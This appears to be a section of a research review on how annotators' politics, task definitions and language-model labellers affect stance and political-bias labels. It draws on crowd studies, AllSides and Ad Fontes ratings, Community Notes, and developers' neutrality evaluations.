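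At least three workers judged each tweet in each of six conditions. In one condition they saw only the tweet, and in the other five they also saw information about its writer. This information is needed because a tweet alone may not show which candidate its writer supports. In one example, the writer is settling in for the debate and hopes "to hear an adult conversation". The tweet favours neither candidate, but the writer's profile mentions enjoying Hillary Clinton and progressive politics.

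The table shows the average share of workers who chose the majority label. It also shows how well a classifier trained on each set of majority labels did on 318 other users, whose stances the researchers had determined from their full timelines. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 here.)

| What workers saw besides the tweet | Agreement | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Name and profile picture | 0.83 | 0.68 |
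| Name, picture and profile description | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Two previous tweets | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Two previous political tweets | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Party registration | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| All six conditions combined | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Agreement was high within every condition, but the majority label often differed between conditions. The six majority labels were identical for only 43% of the tweets. A researcher who had used only one condition would have seen high agreement and could not have known that another reasonable design would have changed many of the labels.

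When missing information changed a label, it usually made the label neutral and seldom reversed the stance. Joseph and colleagues built a statistical model, also called ConStance, that infers each writer's true stance and estimates how each condition distorts it. For a Trump supporter's tweet shown alone, the model estimates that an ideal annotator would choose "Trump" about 65% of the time, the neutral option about 35% of the time, and "Clinton" almost never.

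Showing workers the writer's party registration had the opposite effect. Workers who saw it tended to pick a candidate even when the model inferred that the writer was neutral. Joseph and colleagues read 90 tweets with conflicting labels and found that these workers were often wrong because they paid too little attention to the text. They still tied for the highest agreement of any condition, partly because they all saw the same party label.

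Whether a label is wrong depends on the goal. Joseph and colleagues wanted the stance of the person, so a worker who saw no stance in an uninformative tweet was wrong if its writer supported Clinton. If the goal is the stance of the text, that worker was right, and the workers who relied on the writer's profile read too much into the tweet. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's coders face the same ambiguity, because a party's record is good evidence of the party's views but poor evidence of what a sentence states.

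Joseph and colleagues did not study the workers' own politics, but they found that differences between individual workers mattered. Their full model reached an F1 of 0.77, and leaving out either the conditions or the workers' identities reduced this to 0.75. Leaving out the workers' identities also raised the log-loss, a measure of error in the model's probabilities, from 0.57 to 0.65, whereas leaving out the conditions did not change it. Some of the differences between workers could be political, but they could equally come from carelessness or from different habits in using the neutral option.

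### Changing the definition

A vague question leaves annotators to decide what to look for, and people with different politics might decide differently. If this causes affiliation effects, clearer definitions should remove them.

Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, measured how much the definition of bias can affect people's ratings of news articles. Their 354 American participants each read six articles from a pool of 300 and rated, from 1 to 6, how much they agreed that each article contained linguistic, gender, political and context bias. The study randomly assigned each participant one of three definitions of each kind of bias, in either a short or a long version.

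The definitions of linguistic bias concerned loaded word choice, grammar that hides who is responsible, and demeaning labels. One definition of political bias concerned favourable or unfavourable evaluation, another which issues an article covers, and a third framing the same facts as success or failure. An article can show one of these and be neutral on the others.

| Kind of bias | Largest gap between definitions (points) | Alpha among people with the same definition |
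|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Gender | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Context | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Political | 0.19 | 0.56 |

Participants saw the most linguistic bias when the definition was about word choice and the least when it was about demeaning labels. Lengthening a definition with explanation and examples mattered much less than changing the concept, and had a detectable effect only for linguistic bias. Except for context bias, definitions made the most difference to articles in the middle of the scale, which annotators with only two labels would have to call "biased" or "neutral".

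Political bias was the least sensitive to how it was defined, and annotators agreed on it far more than on the other types of bias. People seem to bring a fairly similar idea of political bias to the task, whatever the instructions. Vague wording is therefore a less likely cause of disagreement about political bias than about linguistic bias, for example. The high agreement is at odds with the low agreement in *MBIC*, but annotators there judged single sentences and had to choose between two labels.

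Wessel and colleagues also used an equivalence test to check whether the effect of participants' political orientation on their ratings was small enough to ignore. For all four kinds of bias, the effect was within 0.10 points of zero, the limit they had set in advance. They conclude that the definition matters more than the annotator's politics.

Orientation ran from 0 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), so if the limit of 0.10 applies to each step, people at opposite ends could still differ by up to 0.7 points, which is more than the difference made by the definitions of political bias. A more serious problem is that the test averages over articles from left, centre and right outlets, so opposite partisan readings would cancel out. The result is good evidence that neither side is much readier to see bias in general, but it doesn't show whether partisans read particular articles differently.

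#### Does the partisan gap depend on the instructions?

In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) compared the partisan gap under different instructions. They recruited 1,013 Americans, split almost equally among liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each person received one of four guidelines at random and applied it to about ten sentences on cloning or the minimum wage. Every group labelled all 600 sentences under every guideline, so differences between the groups' totals can't be due to one group seeing harder sentences.

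The annotators were looking for arguments, not for bias or neutrality. The guidelines, which the researchers adapted from earlier projects, become progressively more demanding:

- Guideline 1 accepts any opinionated claim related to the topic.
- Guideline 2 requires the claim to support or contest the topic clearly.
- Guideline 3 requires evidence or reasoning for or against the topic.
- Guideline 4 requires evidence that clearly supports or contests it.

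Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly under guideline 1. Under the other three guidelines, conservatives marked significantly more sentences as arguments than liberals did (p ≤ 0.01, p ≤ 0.0001 and p ≤ 0.001). Each group gave 1,200 labels per guideline. In a simple yes-or-no comparison of that size, a gap has to be about five percentage points to reach p = 0.01 and about eight to reach p = 0.0001, so the differences were probably not trivial.

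The loosest guideline produced the smallest gap, which is the opposite of what the vagueness explanation predicts. Jakobsen and colleagues considered whether harder guidelines leave more room for intuition and therefore bias. They accept that this may be true of how often each group found an argument, but reject it as a general explanation because agreement between the groups did not follow the same order. Under guideline 1, for example, the groups used the labels about equally often but agreed poorly on which sentences should get them.

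Another difference between the guidelines may matter more for stance. Guideline 1 does not ask annotators to consider whether a sentence is for or against something. The other three do, and the political gap appeared under those three. Deciding whether a sentence takes a side may be the step that politics affects. One hard case was a sentence predicting that conservatives would "shout back that the idea is a job killer". It contains an argument against a minimum wage, but the writer is mocking the people who make it.

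A significant gap under three guidelines and a non-significant one under the fourth doesn't establish that the gaps differ in size. The tests also treat labels from the same person as independent. Conservative men differed from every other group, so the gap was not really between liberals and conservatives. Conservative women's labels were closer to those of liberal men than to those of conservative men.

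The gap is in a similar direction to the one in the political blog data, where conservatives saw bias more readily. Both results could come from a habit of choosing the "found something" label more often, whatever the question.

Of the three questions annotators answered about vaccine comments in *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse*, only the one about a comment's subject showed a significant link with political affiliation. The researchers describe that question as subjective, but it also had the highest agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.43 for vaccination and 0.45 for regret. If vagueness were the main source of the political difference, the difference should have appeared in the questions with the lowest agreement.

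## Partisan raters of news outlets, crowd-written notes and chatbot answers

Paid annotators in an experiment know that little depends on their labels, but some organisations regularly collect judgements of slant from people whose politics they know or infer, and act on the results. AllSides and Ad Fontes Media, two American companies, rate the political bias of news outlets. X lets its users decide which corrections appear under misleading posts. Researchers have also asked thousands of Americans to rate the slant of chatbot answers.

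### Blind ratings of news outlets

AllSides sorts outlets into five categories: Left, Lean Left, Center, Lean Right and Right. *February 2023 Blind Bias Survey Results* (Mastrine, Weinzierl and Gable, 2023) describes one of its methods, a blind survey. Staff took ten headlines and the openings of two articles from each of five outlets and removed anything that identified the source. The 1,125 respondents placed themselves in one of the same five categories with the help of a questionnaire and also gave their party. They then rated each outlet's items as a set on a scale from left to right.

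AllSides reports the ratings on a scale from −9 (left) to +9 (right) and counts anything between −0.99 and +0.99 as Center. It averages the ratings within each of the five groups of respondents and then averages the five results, so a large group has no more influence than a small one.

| Outlet | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Overall | AllSides' label after the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
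| One America News | 2.63 | 1.88 | 1.37 | 2.06 | Right |
| Fox News | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.13 | 3.01 | Right |
| CNN | −1.05 | −0.52 | 0.07 | −0.67 | Lean Left |
| CNBC | −0.68 | −1.24 | −1.90 | −1.35 | Center |
| Axios | −1.65 | −2.27 | −3.01 | −2.35 | Lean Left |

Republicans rated four of the five outlets further left than Democrats did. This is the relative hostile media effect, in which the parties disagree only about how much an outlet slants. The exception is CNN, which Democrats rated further left than Republicans did.

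The parties differ by 1.1 to 1.5 points on a scale 18 points long. These gaps are probably too large to be due to chance, judging from the spread of the ratings and the number of raters. But individual raters differed far more than the parties did. The middle half of all ratings covered 2.8 points for CNBC and 5.2 for Fox News.

Even so, Democrats and Republicans would have given four of the five outlets different labels. Democrats alone would have labeled CNBC Center and CNN Lean Left, and Republicans alone would have done the reverse. A modest difference in ratings can change whether an outlet is labeled neutral if the outlet is close to a cutoff, and the same is true of borderline texts in a stance dataset.

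Raters agree more about outlets with a strong slant. In 2025 surveys reported by AllSides, every group rated both the Daily Beast (AllSides, 2025) and the news channel MS NOW (AllSides, December 2025) as Left. AllSides' *Rating the Bias of Straight Arrow News, The Free Press, The Bulwark* (2026) describes a survey of 643 people that included two less clear cases. On average, respondents who identified as Left rated Vox as Center, those who identified as Lean Left or Center rated it as Lean Left, and those who identified as Lean Right or Right rated it as Left. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, averaged −0.02, almost exactly in the middle, although about 40% of respondents placed it on the left and another 40% on the right. An average near zero can therefore mean that readers see no slant or that they see opposite slants. Party doesn't explain the split over *Reason*, because Democrats, independents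 and Republicans all put it in the Center on average.

#### Choosing the articles and the final label

The choice of articles may matter more than who rates them. In AllSides surveys, respondents rated The Bulwark, an outlet critical of Donald Trump, at −6.57 in March 2026 and −1.60 in May. That five-point change is more than three times the largest party gap in the table. The respondents also changed between surveys, so the articles may not account for all of it, but ten or twelve items are a small sample of any outlet.

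Giving every group equal weight also has a drawback, because a few unusual respondents can move a small group's average. In the AllSides survey of August and September 2025, 28 people identified as Right and 171 as Lean Right, so each Right respondent counted about six times as much as each Lean Right respondent.

AllSides also sometimes departs from the survey result. In 2023 respondents rated CNBC Lean Left overall, but a panel of three reviewers, from the left, centre and right, rated it Center, and AllSides kept that label. Staff also departed from the survey for CNN and One America News. Mastrine and colleagues don't regard any rating as strictly accurate, because they think bias depends on who is judging it. AllSides' ratings are therefore better evidence of how perceptions differ than of which perception is right.

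### Panels that discuss their scores

Ad Fontes Media uses a small number of trained raters instead of a large survey. Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, describe how an analyst from the left, one from the centre and one from the right read the same article and score it separately. The bias scale runs from −42 (left) to +42 (right). If the three scores fall within eight points of each other, the company averages them. Otherwise the analysts explain their reasoning and may change their scores. If the scores are still more than eight points apart, a second panel rates the article.

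The company classifies its 40 analysts by how they describe themselves, their views on 23 topics and their colleagues' opinion of where they belong. *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (Otero, 2021) describes an earlier version that used a points system. Analysts answered questions on 18 issues on a scale from −2 ("decidedly to the left") to +2 ("decidedly to the right"). The company classified analysts as left-leaning or right-leaning if their total was more than ten points from zero, and as centrist if it was within four points. It decided the cases in between individually.

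An article that scores near zero isn't necessarily neutral. Otero and colleagues list four ways an article can get such a score: it can argue for a centrist position, balance opposing arguments, report facts plainly or have nothing to do with politics. The company measures the political positions in an article against those of current elected officials, so the same article's score could change when the parties change.

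Otero and colleagues write that scores are "generally quite close regardless of the analyst's political bias". They report a standard deviation of about three points between analysts but no separate averages for left, centre and right analysts, so scores could still differ consistently by politics. If the left-leaning analyst always scored a liberal article at −3, the centrist at −6 and the right-leaning analyst at −9, the standard deviation would be exactly three. The scores would fall within the eight-point limit, so the panel would have no reason to discuss them, and the published average would be −6, the same as the centrist's score.

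The rule also limits the spread of the final scores, since three scores within eight points of one another can't have a standard deviation above 4.6. If the company calculated its figure from scores that analysts had already discussed, the figure partly reflects the rule. Training also reduces the spread, because new analysts receive 30 to 35 hours of it and their scores don't count until they rarely give outlying ratings.

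Analysts' scores from before discussion would show how much their politics matters. Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology* reports more than 283,800 individual ratings, enough for the company to measure even a tiny gap between left-leaning and right-leaning analysts. The answer matters beyond the company's chart because Ad Fontes has used these ratings to train a machine-learning model that now scores about 150,000 articles a day. A politically mixed panel can cancel out opposite leanings, but the model will learn any leaning that all three analysts share.

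AllSides has dropped discussion from some of its expert reviews. In a newer method it describes, six reviewers from the left, centre and right rate an outlet independently, which preserves differences that discussion could hide.

### How Community Notes infers a rater's viewpoint

Community Notes lets users of X write short notes that correct a post or add context. Other users rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". These ratings show how people with different views judge the same text, but they don't measure neutrality, because a helpful note can still take a clear side on a factual dispute.

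The system never asks raters for their party. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the project's original title, explain how it works out their viewpoints from their past ratings. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give to note *n* as:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, and fₙ is the note's viewpoint. The product of fᵤ and fₙ raises the prediction when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. The note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint and leniency is iₙ, which X uses to decide whether to show the note.

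For example, let μ be 0.4 and every rater's leniency be zero, with half of the potential raters at a viewpoint of −1 and half at +1. A note with a helpfulness of 0.4 and a viewpoint of zero gets a predicted rating of 0.8 from everyone. A partisan note with a helpfulness of zero and a viewpoint of 0.4 gets 0.8 from raters at +1 and zero from raters at −1. If 90% of the people who actually rate the notes are at +1, the average ratings will be 0.80 and 0.72, so the notes will look about equally good even though their helpfulness scores are 0.4 and zero.

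The formula resembles the annotation models described earlier. Leniency corresponds to an annotator's shift, and the product of the two viewpoints corresponds to the interaction between a person's party and a statement's slant. The researcher supplies party and slant in those models, whereas Community Notes estimates both from the ratings.

The system also excludes raters whose ratings match the algorithm's decisions less than two thirds of the time, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). Like the hidden test questions in a stance dataset, this filter may also remove honest dissenters.

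### Partisanship in the note ratings

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted a version of this model to 212.9 million ratings by 1.07 million people. The main division between raters looked political. Notes about immigration and elections split raters strongly along this division, while notes about scams hardly did. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, cited in the same paper, compared the platform's viewpoint score with outside measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it followed the left–right divide.

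To see how much viewpoint matters, Andreou and Sirivianos used a smaller set of data from July 2026 to predict ratings they had left out when fitting the model. With allowance only for lenient raters and generally helpful notes, the typical error was 0.377 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one viewpoint axis reduced it to 0.309, and a second reduced it to 0.290. The first axis cut the squared error by about a third.

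This is much larger than the party effect in the climate dataset, where party changed only one or two labels in 100, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. One likely reason is that helpfulness ratings, like Sirotkina's image ratings, partly reflect the rater's own attitude. Another is that the algorithm finds whichever division best explains the ratings, and self-reported party usually captures only part of that division.

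The second axis shows a division among raters that party affiliation could miss. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest along it. They infer this from the notes' topics, since nobody asked the raters how much they trust institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. An annotator pool with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still be one-sided on a question like vaccination if nearly all of them trusted health agencies.

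People also tend to write notes that suit their own side. About 71% of notes fell on the same side of the political axis as their author, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Wojcik and colleagues cite research showing that early users, when choosing what to challenge, tended to rate content from the opposing side. But partisan motives don't necessarily make a judgement wrong. MIT Sloan reports that when professional fact-checkers examined 57 tweets that users had flagged as misleading, at least one agreed with the users in 86% of cases.

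Raters can also tick reasons for their choice, including unbiased language for a helpful note and argumentative or biased language for an unhelpful one. These reasons are the closest thing Community Notes has to neutrality labels. Andreou and Sirivianos used only the overall ratings, so their results can't show whether one camp finds a note's tone biased or dislikes what it says. Comparing how often each camp ticks these reasons for the same notes would distinguish these explanations.

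#### A paid fact-checking task

A smaller study that did ask people for their party, *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (Draws, La Barbera and colleagues, 2022), found no clear effect. In it, 302 American crowd workers judged how truthful political statements were, and the researchers compared their answers with those of professional fact-checkers. Neither a worker's party (p = 0.232) nor whether it matched the party behind the statement (p = 0.112) had a significant effect on errors. In earlier data, the researchers had seen signs that Republicans overestimated truthfulness more than others did, but they did not find this in the new sample.

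The more workers liked a speaker, the more they overestimated the truthfulness of that speaker's statements (r = 0.25, or about 6% of the variation in errors). They also rated statements by speakers they liked as more neutral. This second result comes from an unplanned analysis, but it suggests that an annotator's party can be a poor proxy for how they feel about a particular politician.

### How both parties rate chatbot answers

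Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked Americans to judge the political slant of chatbot answers. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researchers put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies. To get answers like those ordinary users would see, they also asked respondents what else they would ask a chatbot and added some of those prompts. Respondents compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them. The 10,007 respondents made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each.

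Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw a left-leaning slant in nearly every model's answers. Google's models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. These results describe the models of early 2025, but the parties' agreement is still informative about human raters.

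Democrats reported a Democratic slant, so any leniency towards their own side wasn't strong enough to prevent that. The head-to-head design may have helped, because a slant is easier to notice beside an answer that has less of it. As in most of the AllSides ratings, people from both parties could identify the same direction of slant. They may still have seen different amounts of it, and the amount determines whether someone calls an answer neutral.

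The researchers also instructed models to be neutral. The answers became more ambivalent, and respondents saw less of a leftward slant in them. The instruction had a particularly strong effect on Republicans' ratings, and Republicans also became slightly more interested in using the models. One possible explanation is that Republicans saw more slant in the original answers, which left more room for improvement. If so, the size of a change in "perceived neutrality" depends on who does the rating, and a company that tested the instruction mostly on Democrats would underestimate its effect. (Developers also run automated neutrality tests, with language models in place of human raters.)

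The questions mostly concerned trade-offs between values, such as those in policy debates, which facts alone can't resolve, so the ratings don't show which answers were accurate. An answer can seem slanted because it takes a side or because it omits a consideration the reader thinks is important.

### Who rates, and how anyone knows their politics

The news and Community Notes ratings come mostly from people who chose to take part. All 1,125 respondents in the 2023 AllSides survey came through the company's emails or its website, so they were probably more interested in media bias than most Americans. In the May 2026 survey, 293 of the 643 respondents came from a nationally representative sample. On Community Notes, people mostly rate posts they come across while using the platform. A small minority casts most of the ratings, so the averages reflect heavy users, whose politics may differ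 from other users'.

Unlike paid annotators, raters on X can help put a correction under a politician's post, which gives partisans a reason to favour their own side. A strong viewpoint effect on X is therefore weak evidence for an equally strong one in a stance dataset.

The algorithm sorts people into opposing camps by how they rate notes, so it would be circular to treat differences between the camps' ratings as proof that politics affects ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos avoided this in one test by leaving out all notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine, estimating each rater's position from eight other topics, and then predicting the ratings on the two omitted topics. Using both axes cut the squared error by about half compared with a model without viewpoints.

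X users' viewpoints therefore carry over from one subject to another, but the test can't show how much of this is due to party. For both topics, the second axis improved the predictions more than the first, which is more political. If X asked even a few thousand raters which party they support, researchers could compare predictions based on party with those based on past ratings.

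## Language models as annotators

Language models now do much of the labelling that researchers used to pay annotators to do. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers that tested models as annotators or gave advice on using them, and 85 recommended using models under at least some conditions.

A language model belongs to no party, but it has learned from its training text what each party stands for, and its labels may match one party's reading of a text better than the other's. Either this knowledge or this closer match could skew a dataset as a one-sided annotator pool does, and more thoroughly, because a single model can label every text.

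### Adding a party's name to a statement

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, repeated the Austrian experiment in which human coders judged immigration statements under different parties' names. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The models received the coders' original instructions and had to label each of 200 statements as positive toward immigration and multiculturalism, negative, or "neutral or unclear".

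Every model labelled every statement without a party name and with each of four party names, in a new session each time. Vallejo Vera and Driggers ran the whole set ten times and used each model's most common label.

Party names shifted the models' labels in the directions that the parties' reputations would suggest. On average, the Greens' name raised the share of positive labels by 13.9 percentage points, and the radical-right FPÖ's name raised the share of negative labels by 17.2. The models also reacted to the names of the two mainstream parties, which had no detectable effect on human coders. The centre-left SPÖ's name raised the share of positive labels by 6.7 points, and the centre-right ÖVP's name made labels slightly more negative.

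The neutral category shrank by only three points under the Greens' name and by about one point under the SPÖ's or the FPÖ's. But *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the Greens' name added 45.6 points to "positive" and took 38.3 from "neutral".

Both sets of figures come from the same labels. The small ones average over all the statements, many of which are so clear that no name would change their label. The large ones describe a statement in the middle of the range, which the models would usually call neutral if they saw no name. The published coefficients give these probabilities for such a statement:

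| Name on the statement | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 77% | 14% |
| Greens | 1% | 39% | 60% |
| SPÖ | 3% | 65% | 32% |
| ÖVP | 12% | 78% | 10% |
| FPÖ | 59% | 40% | 1% |

A radical party's name therefore halves the chance that a borderline statement is labelled neutral. The total number of neutral labels stays almost the same because statements that go against a party's reputation become neutral, as they did with the human coders. The human coders' labels shifted less. In a comparable model of their labels, the Greens' name raised "positive" by 22 points and lowered "neutral" by 19.

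The models' changes were also more one-directional. When the SPÖ's name appeared, GPT-4o moved 18% of its labels from neutral to positive and none from neutral to negative, whereas human coders moved similar shares each way. When a researcher averages many labels, changes in one direction shift the average, while changes in both directions partly cancel out.

Telling the models to disregard the party did not remove the effect, but it disappeared when the subject was less divisive. Vallejo Vera and Driggers added the same names to 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on issues where the parties have no well-known positions, and found no systematic differences between parties. The effect seems to occur only on topics where everyone knows the parties' positions, which are common in stance datasets.

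Knowledge about parties distorts language models' stance labels for single texts, as it does human coders' labels, but it helps when a researcher wants to measure the party's own position. Benoit et al. (2025) averaged several models' estimates of party positions on six issues and found that the averages correlated highly with country specialists' ratings.

Deleting party names may not keep this knowledge out of stance labels. In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, GPT-4, a model from 2023, identified American politicians' party from a single social media message with 93.4% accuracy. A party inferred this way could, in principle, affect a model's stance labels even when the text doesn't name it.

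All four models in the party-name experiment are now out of date. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, and Meta followed Llama 3.1 with Llama 4. Newer models may behave differently, but the newer models in the study were not clearly less sensitive to party names, since GPT-4o reacted to the ÖVP's name and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did not.

### Telling a model whose view to take

Some researchers hope to replace a politically mixed pool of annotators with one model that answers as a Democrat and then as a Republican. To test this, they need texts that real Democrats and Republicans have already labelled, such as the climate opinions collected by Luo and colleagues. The model has to reproduce both the direction and the size of the gap between the two parties' labels, which was only about two "agree" labels in 100 in that dataset. A model that exaggerated the differences between the parties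 might produce a gap of 20 in the right direction but still misrepresent both groups.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers asked the models to answer as an "average citizen" or a "citizen with low information", but did not use partisan roles. Neither role significantly changed the labels for statements without a party name, but both led the models to rate statements from the Greens and the SPÖ slightly more positively. The researchers suggest that the models treat such citizens as relying heavily on party labels.

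I doubt that the partisan roles explain the result, because the instruction to ignore the party had the same effect. Any rewording of the prompt might have had that effect too. A test of partisan roles therefore needs a control, such as a role with no political content, to separate the effect of "Republican" from the effect of a longer prompt.

Work on toxic language suggests another way such a test could mislead. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on five datasets with different definitions of toxic, hateful or offensive text. The models labelled fewer texts as toxic when given a narrower definition. But when a model had mislabelled a text, a better prompt corrected the label only 34.8% of the time, and confident mistakes were the hardest to correct. If the same is true of political labels, a model given a role could produce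 the right number of neutral labels but put many of them on the wrong texts, so researchers should compare the labels text by text.

### People and GPT-4o on the same articles

*BiasLab* (Solaiman, 2025) compared human and model labels for 300 American news articles about events from 2016 to 2018. Two Mechanical Turk workers rated each article's tone towards the Republican Party and, separately, towards the Democratic Party, from "very positive" through "neutral" to "very negative". Solaiman turned the ratings into one label per article: Left, Center or Right. GPT-4o answered the same questions from each article's title and three excerpts.

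GPT-4o's labels matched the outlet's known leaning for 59% of the articles, and the workers' labels matched for 48%. This doesn't show that GPT-4o labeled the articles more accurately, because every outlet in the set was partisan and "Center" therefore counted as a mistake, even for a balanced article. The workers settled on "Center" for 72 articles, and Solaiman notes that people used it more than GPT-4o did. On the 198 articles where the workers settled on a side, they matched the outlet 73% of the time.

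The human labels also understate how often people saw no slant. When one worker chose "Center" and the other chose a side, that side became the final label. Solaiman reasoned that "Center" often meant uncertainty, and at least one worker seemed to use it as a safe default.

GPT-4o's most common error was labeling articles from right-leaning outlets as Left, and Solaiman concludes that people and the model both struggle with subtly right-leaning text. The error was common partly because right-leaning outlets supplied 202 of the 300 articles. Even with equal error rates on both sides, it would be about twice as common as the opposite error.

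Solaiman's precision and recall figures imply that the workers mistook one side for the other at nearly equal rates, labelling about 38 of the 202 right-leaning articles Left (19%) and about 17 of the 98 left-leaning articles Right (17%). The difference was larger for articles that ended up as "Center" or in dispute, which made up about 37% of the right-leaning articles and 27% of the left-leaning ones. This is consistent with readers missing subtle right-leaning cues, but a gap of this size could be due to chance, and the right-leaning articles may have been milder.

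Solaiman did not record the workers' politics, so *BiasLab* can't show whether GPT-4o's labels are closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. The workers' politics may well have affected their labels, since some annotators in a pilot round treated any criticism of Donald Trump as left-leaning.

### How the choice of model and prompt changes the conclusion

Choosing a model is in some ways like choosing an annotator. On the Austrian statements without party names, OpenAI's models gave more negative labels than either the Llama models or the human coders. Vallejo Vera and Driggers report an average alpha of about 0.61 between the four models, and mostly above 0.8 between repeated runs of the same model. Running one model ten times to check reliability therefore gives a high alpha from what is effectively one annotator.

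Baumann and colleagues measured how such differences affect research findings. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including stance and ideology, and had 18 models produce 13 million labels with various prompts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the reference labels supported. The risk for a hypothesis is the share of reasonable combinations of model and prompt that lead to a wrong conclusion, so if seven of 20 do, the risk is 35%.

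The average risk was about 31% for the best models tested and 50% for the smallest. It was 5% for detecting humour but above 65% for classifying ideology with some combinations. The models missed real differences more often than they produced false ones. Newer models have come out since 2025, and more accurate models carried less risk, but accuracy explained little of the variation.

By choosing among the models and prompts in the study, a researcher who wanted a particular result could produce a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had no true effect, and could reverse the direction of 68.3% of the true effects. No style of prompt was reliably safer, and prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. The choice of prompt could still change a conclusion, because a small change in wording can move a borderline result across the significance threshold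 in either direction. When the p-value was near 0.05, the error rate approached 70%.

Agreement among human annotators did not predict the risk, so a high human alpha doesn't mean a model can safely do the task. The reference labels are also a weakness, because if they came from a politically one-sided pool of annotators, a model that reproduced the pool's lean would be scored as correct.

Party names could be a particular problem because many studies compare parties. Based on Vallejo Vera and Driggers' averages, the models would label about 56% of the Austrian statements positive if they were attributed to the Greens and 26% if they were attributed to the FPÖ. A researcher who left the names in could report a 30-point difference between two parties that had used the same words.

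### How OpenAI and Anthropic grade neutrality

Developers also use models to judge whether chatbot answers are politically neutral. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October of that year, describes a test with about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, each with five questions ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looks for five faults:

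- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers it wrote to illustrate its own standard of objectivity. OpenAI mentions no check against raters from either party.

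Such a check would help explain why charged liberal questions drew more bias from the models than charged conservative ones did. The models may echo liberals more readily, the liberal questions may be more heated, or the grader may detect liberal language more readily. One liberal question includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and its conservative counterpart includes the claim that the country "is being invaded". Democrats and Republicans might disagree about which is more extreme.

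Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published a month later, compares answers in pairs. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. For example, one request may be to argue for a policy and the other to argue against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair of answers by choosing whether the first is better, the second is better, or both are similarly helpful. According to the test's documentation, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

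Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mainly against other models. Sonnet agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another on 85%. Because most pairs were even-handed, agreement between Sonnet and GPT-5 was much lower after correcting for chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.55). Anthropic does not report the human graders' political affiliations.

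The two graders also seemed to apply different standards of neutrality. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that they disagreed most when grading Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. Claude marked such pairs as uneven because the other answer made a real argument for its side.

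The published score could also hide a partisan difference between graders, because it doesn't record which answer was better. Suppose a Democrat thinks the conservative request got the better answer, and a Republican thinks the liberal one did. Both would mark the pair as uneven, so the score would count them as agreeing. Anthropic could detect this by having people from both parties grade the same pairs and reporting which answer each group thought was better. The two groups might well agree, as they did in the study of chatbot slant that Stanford Graduate School of Business reported.

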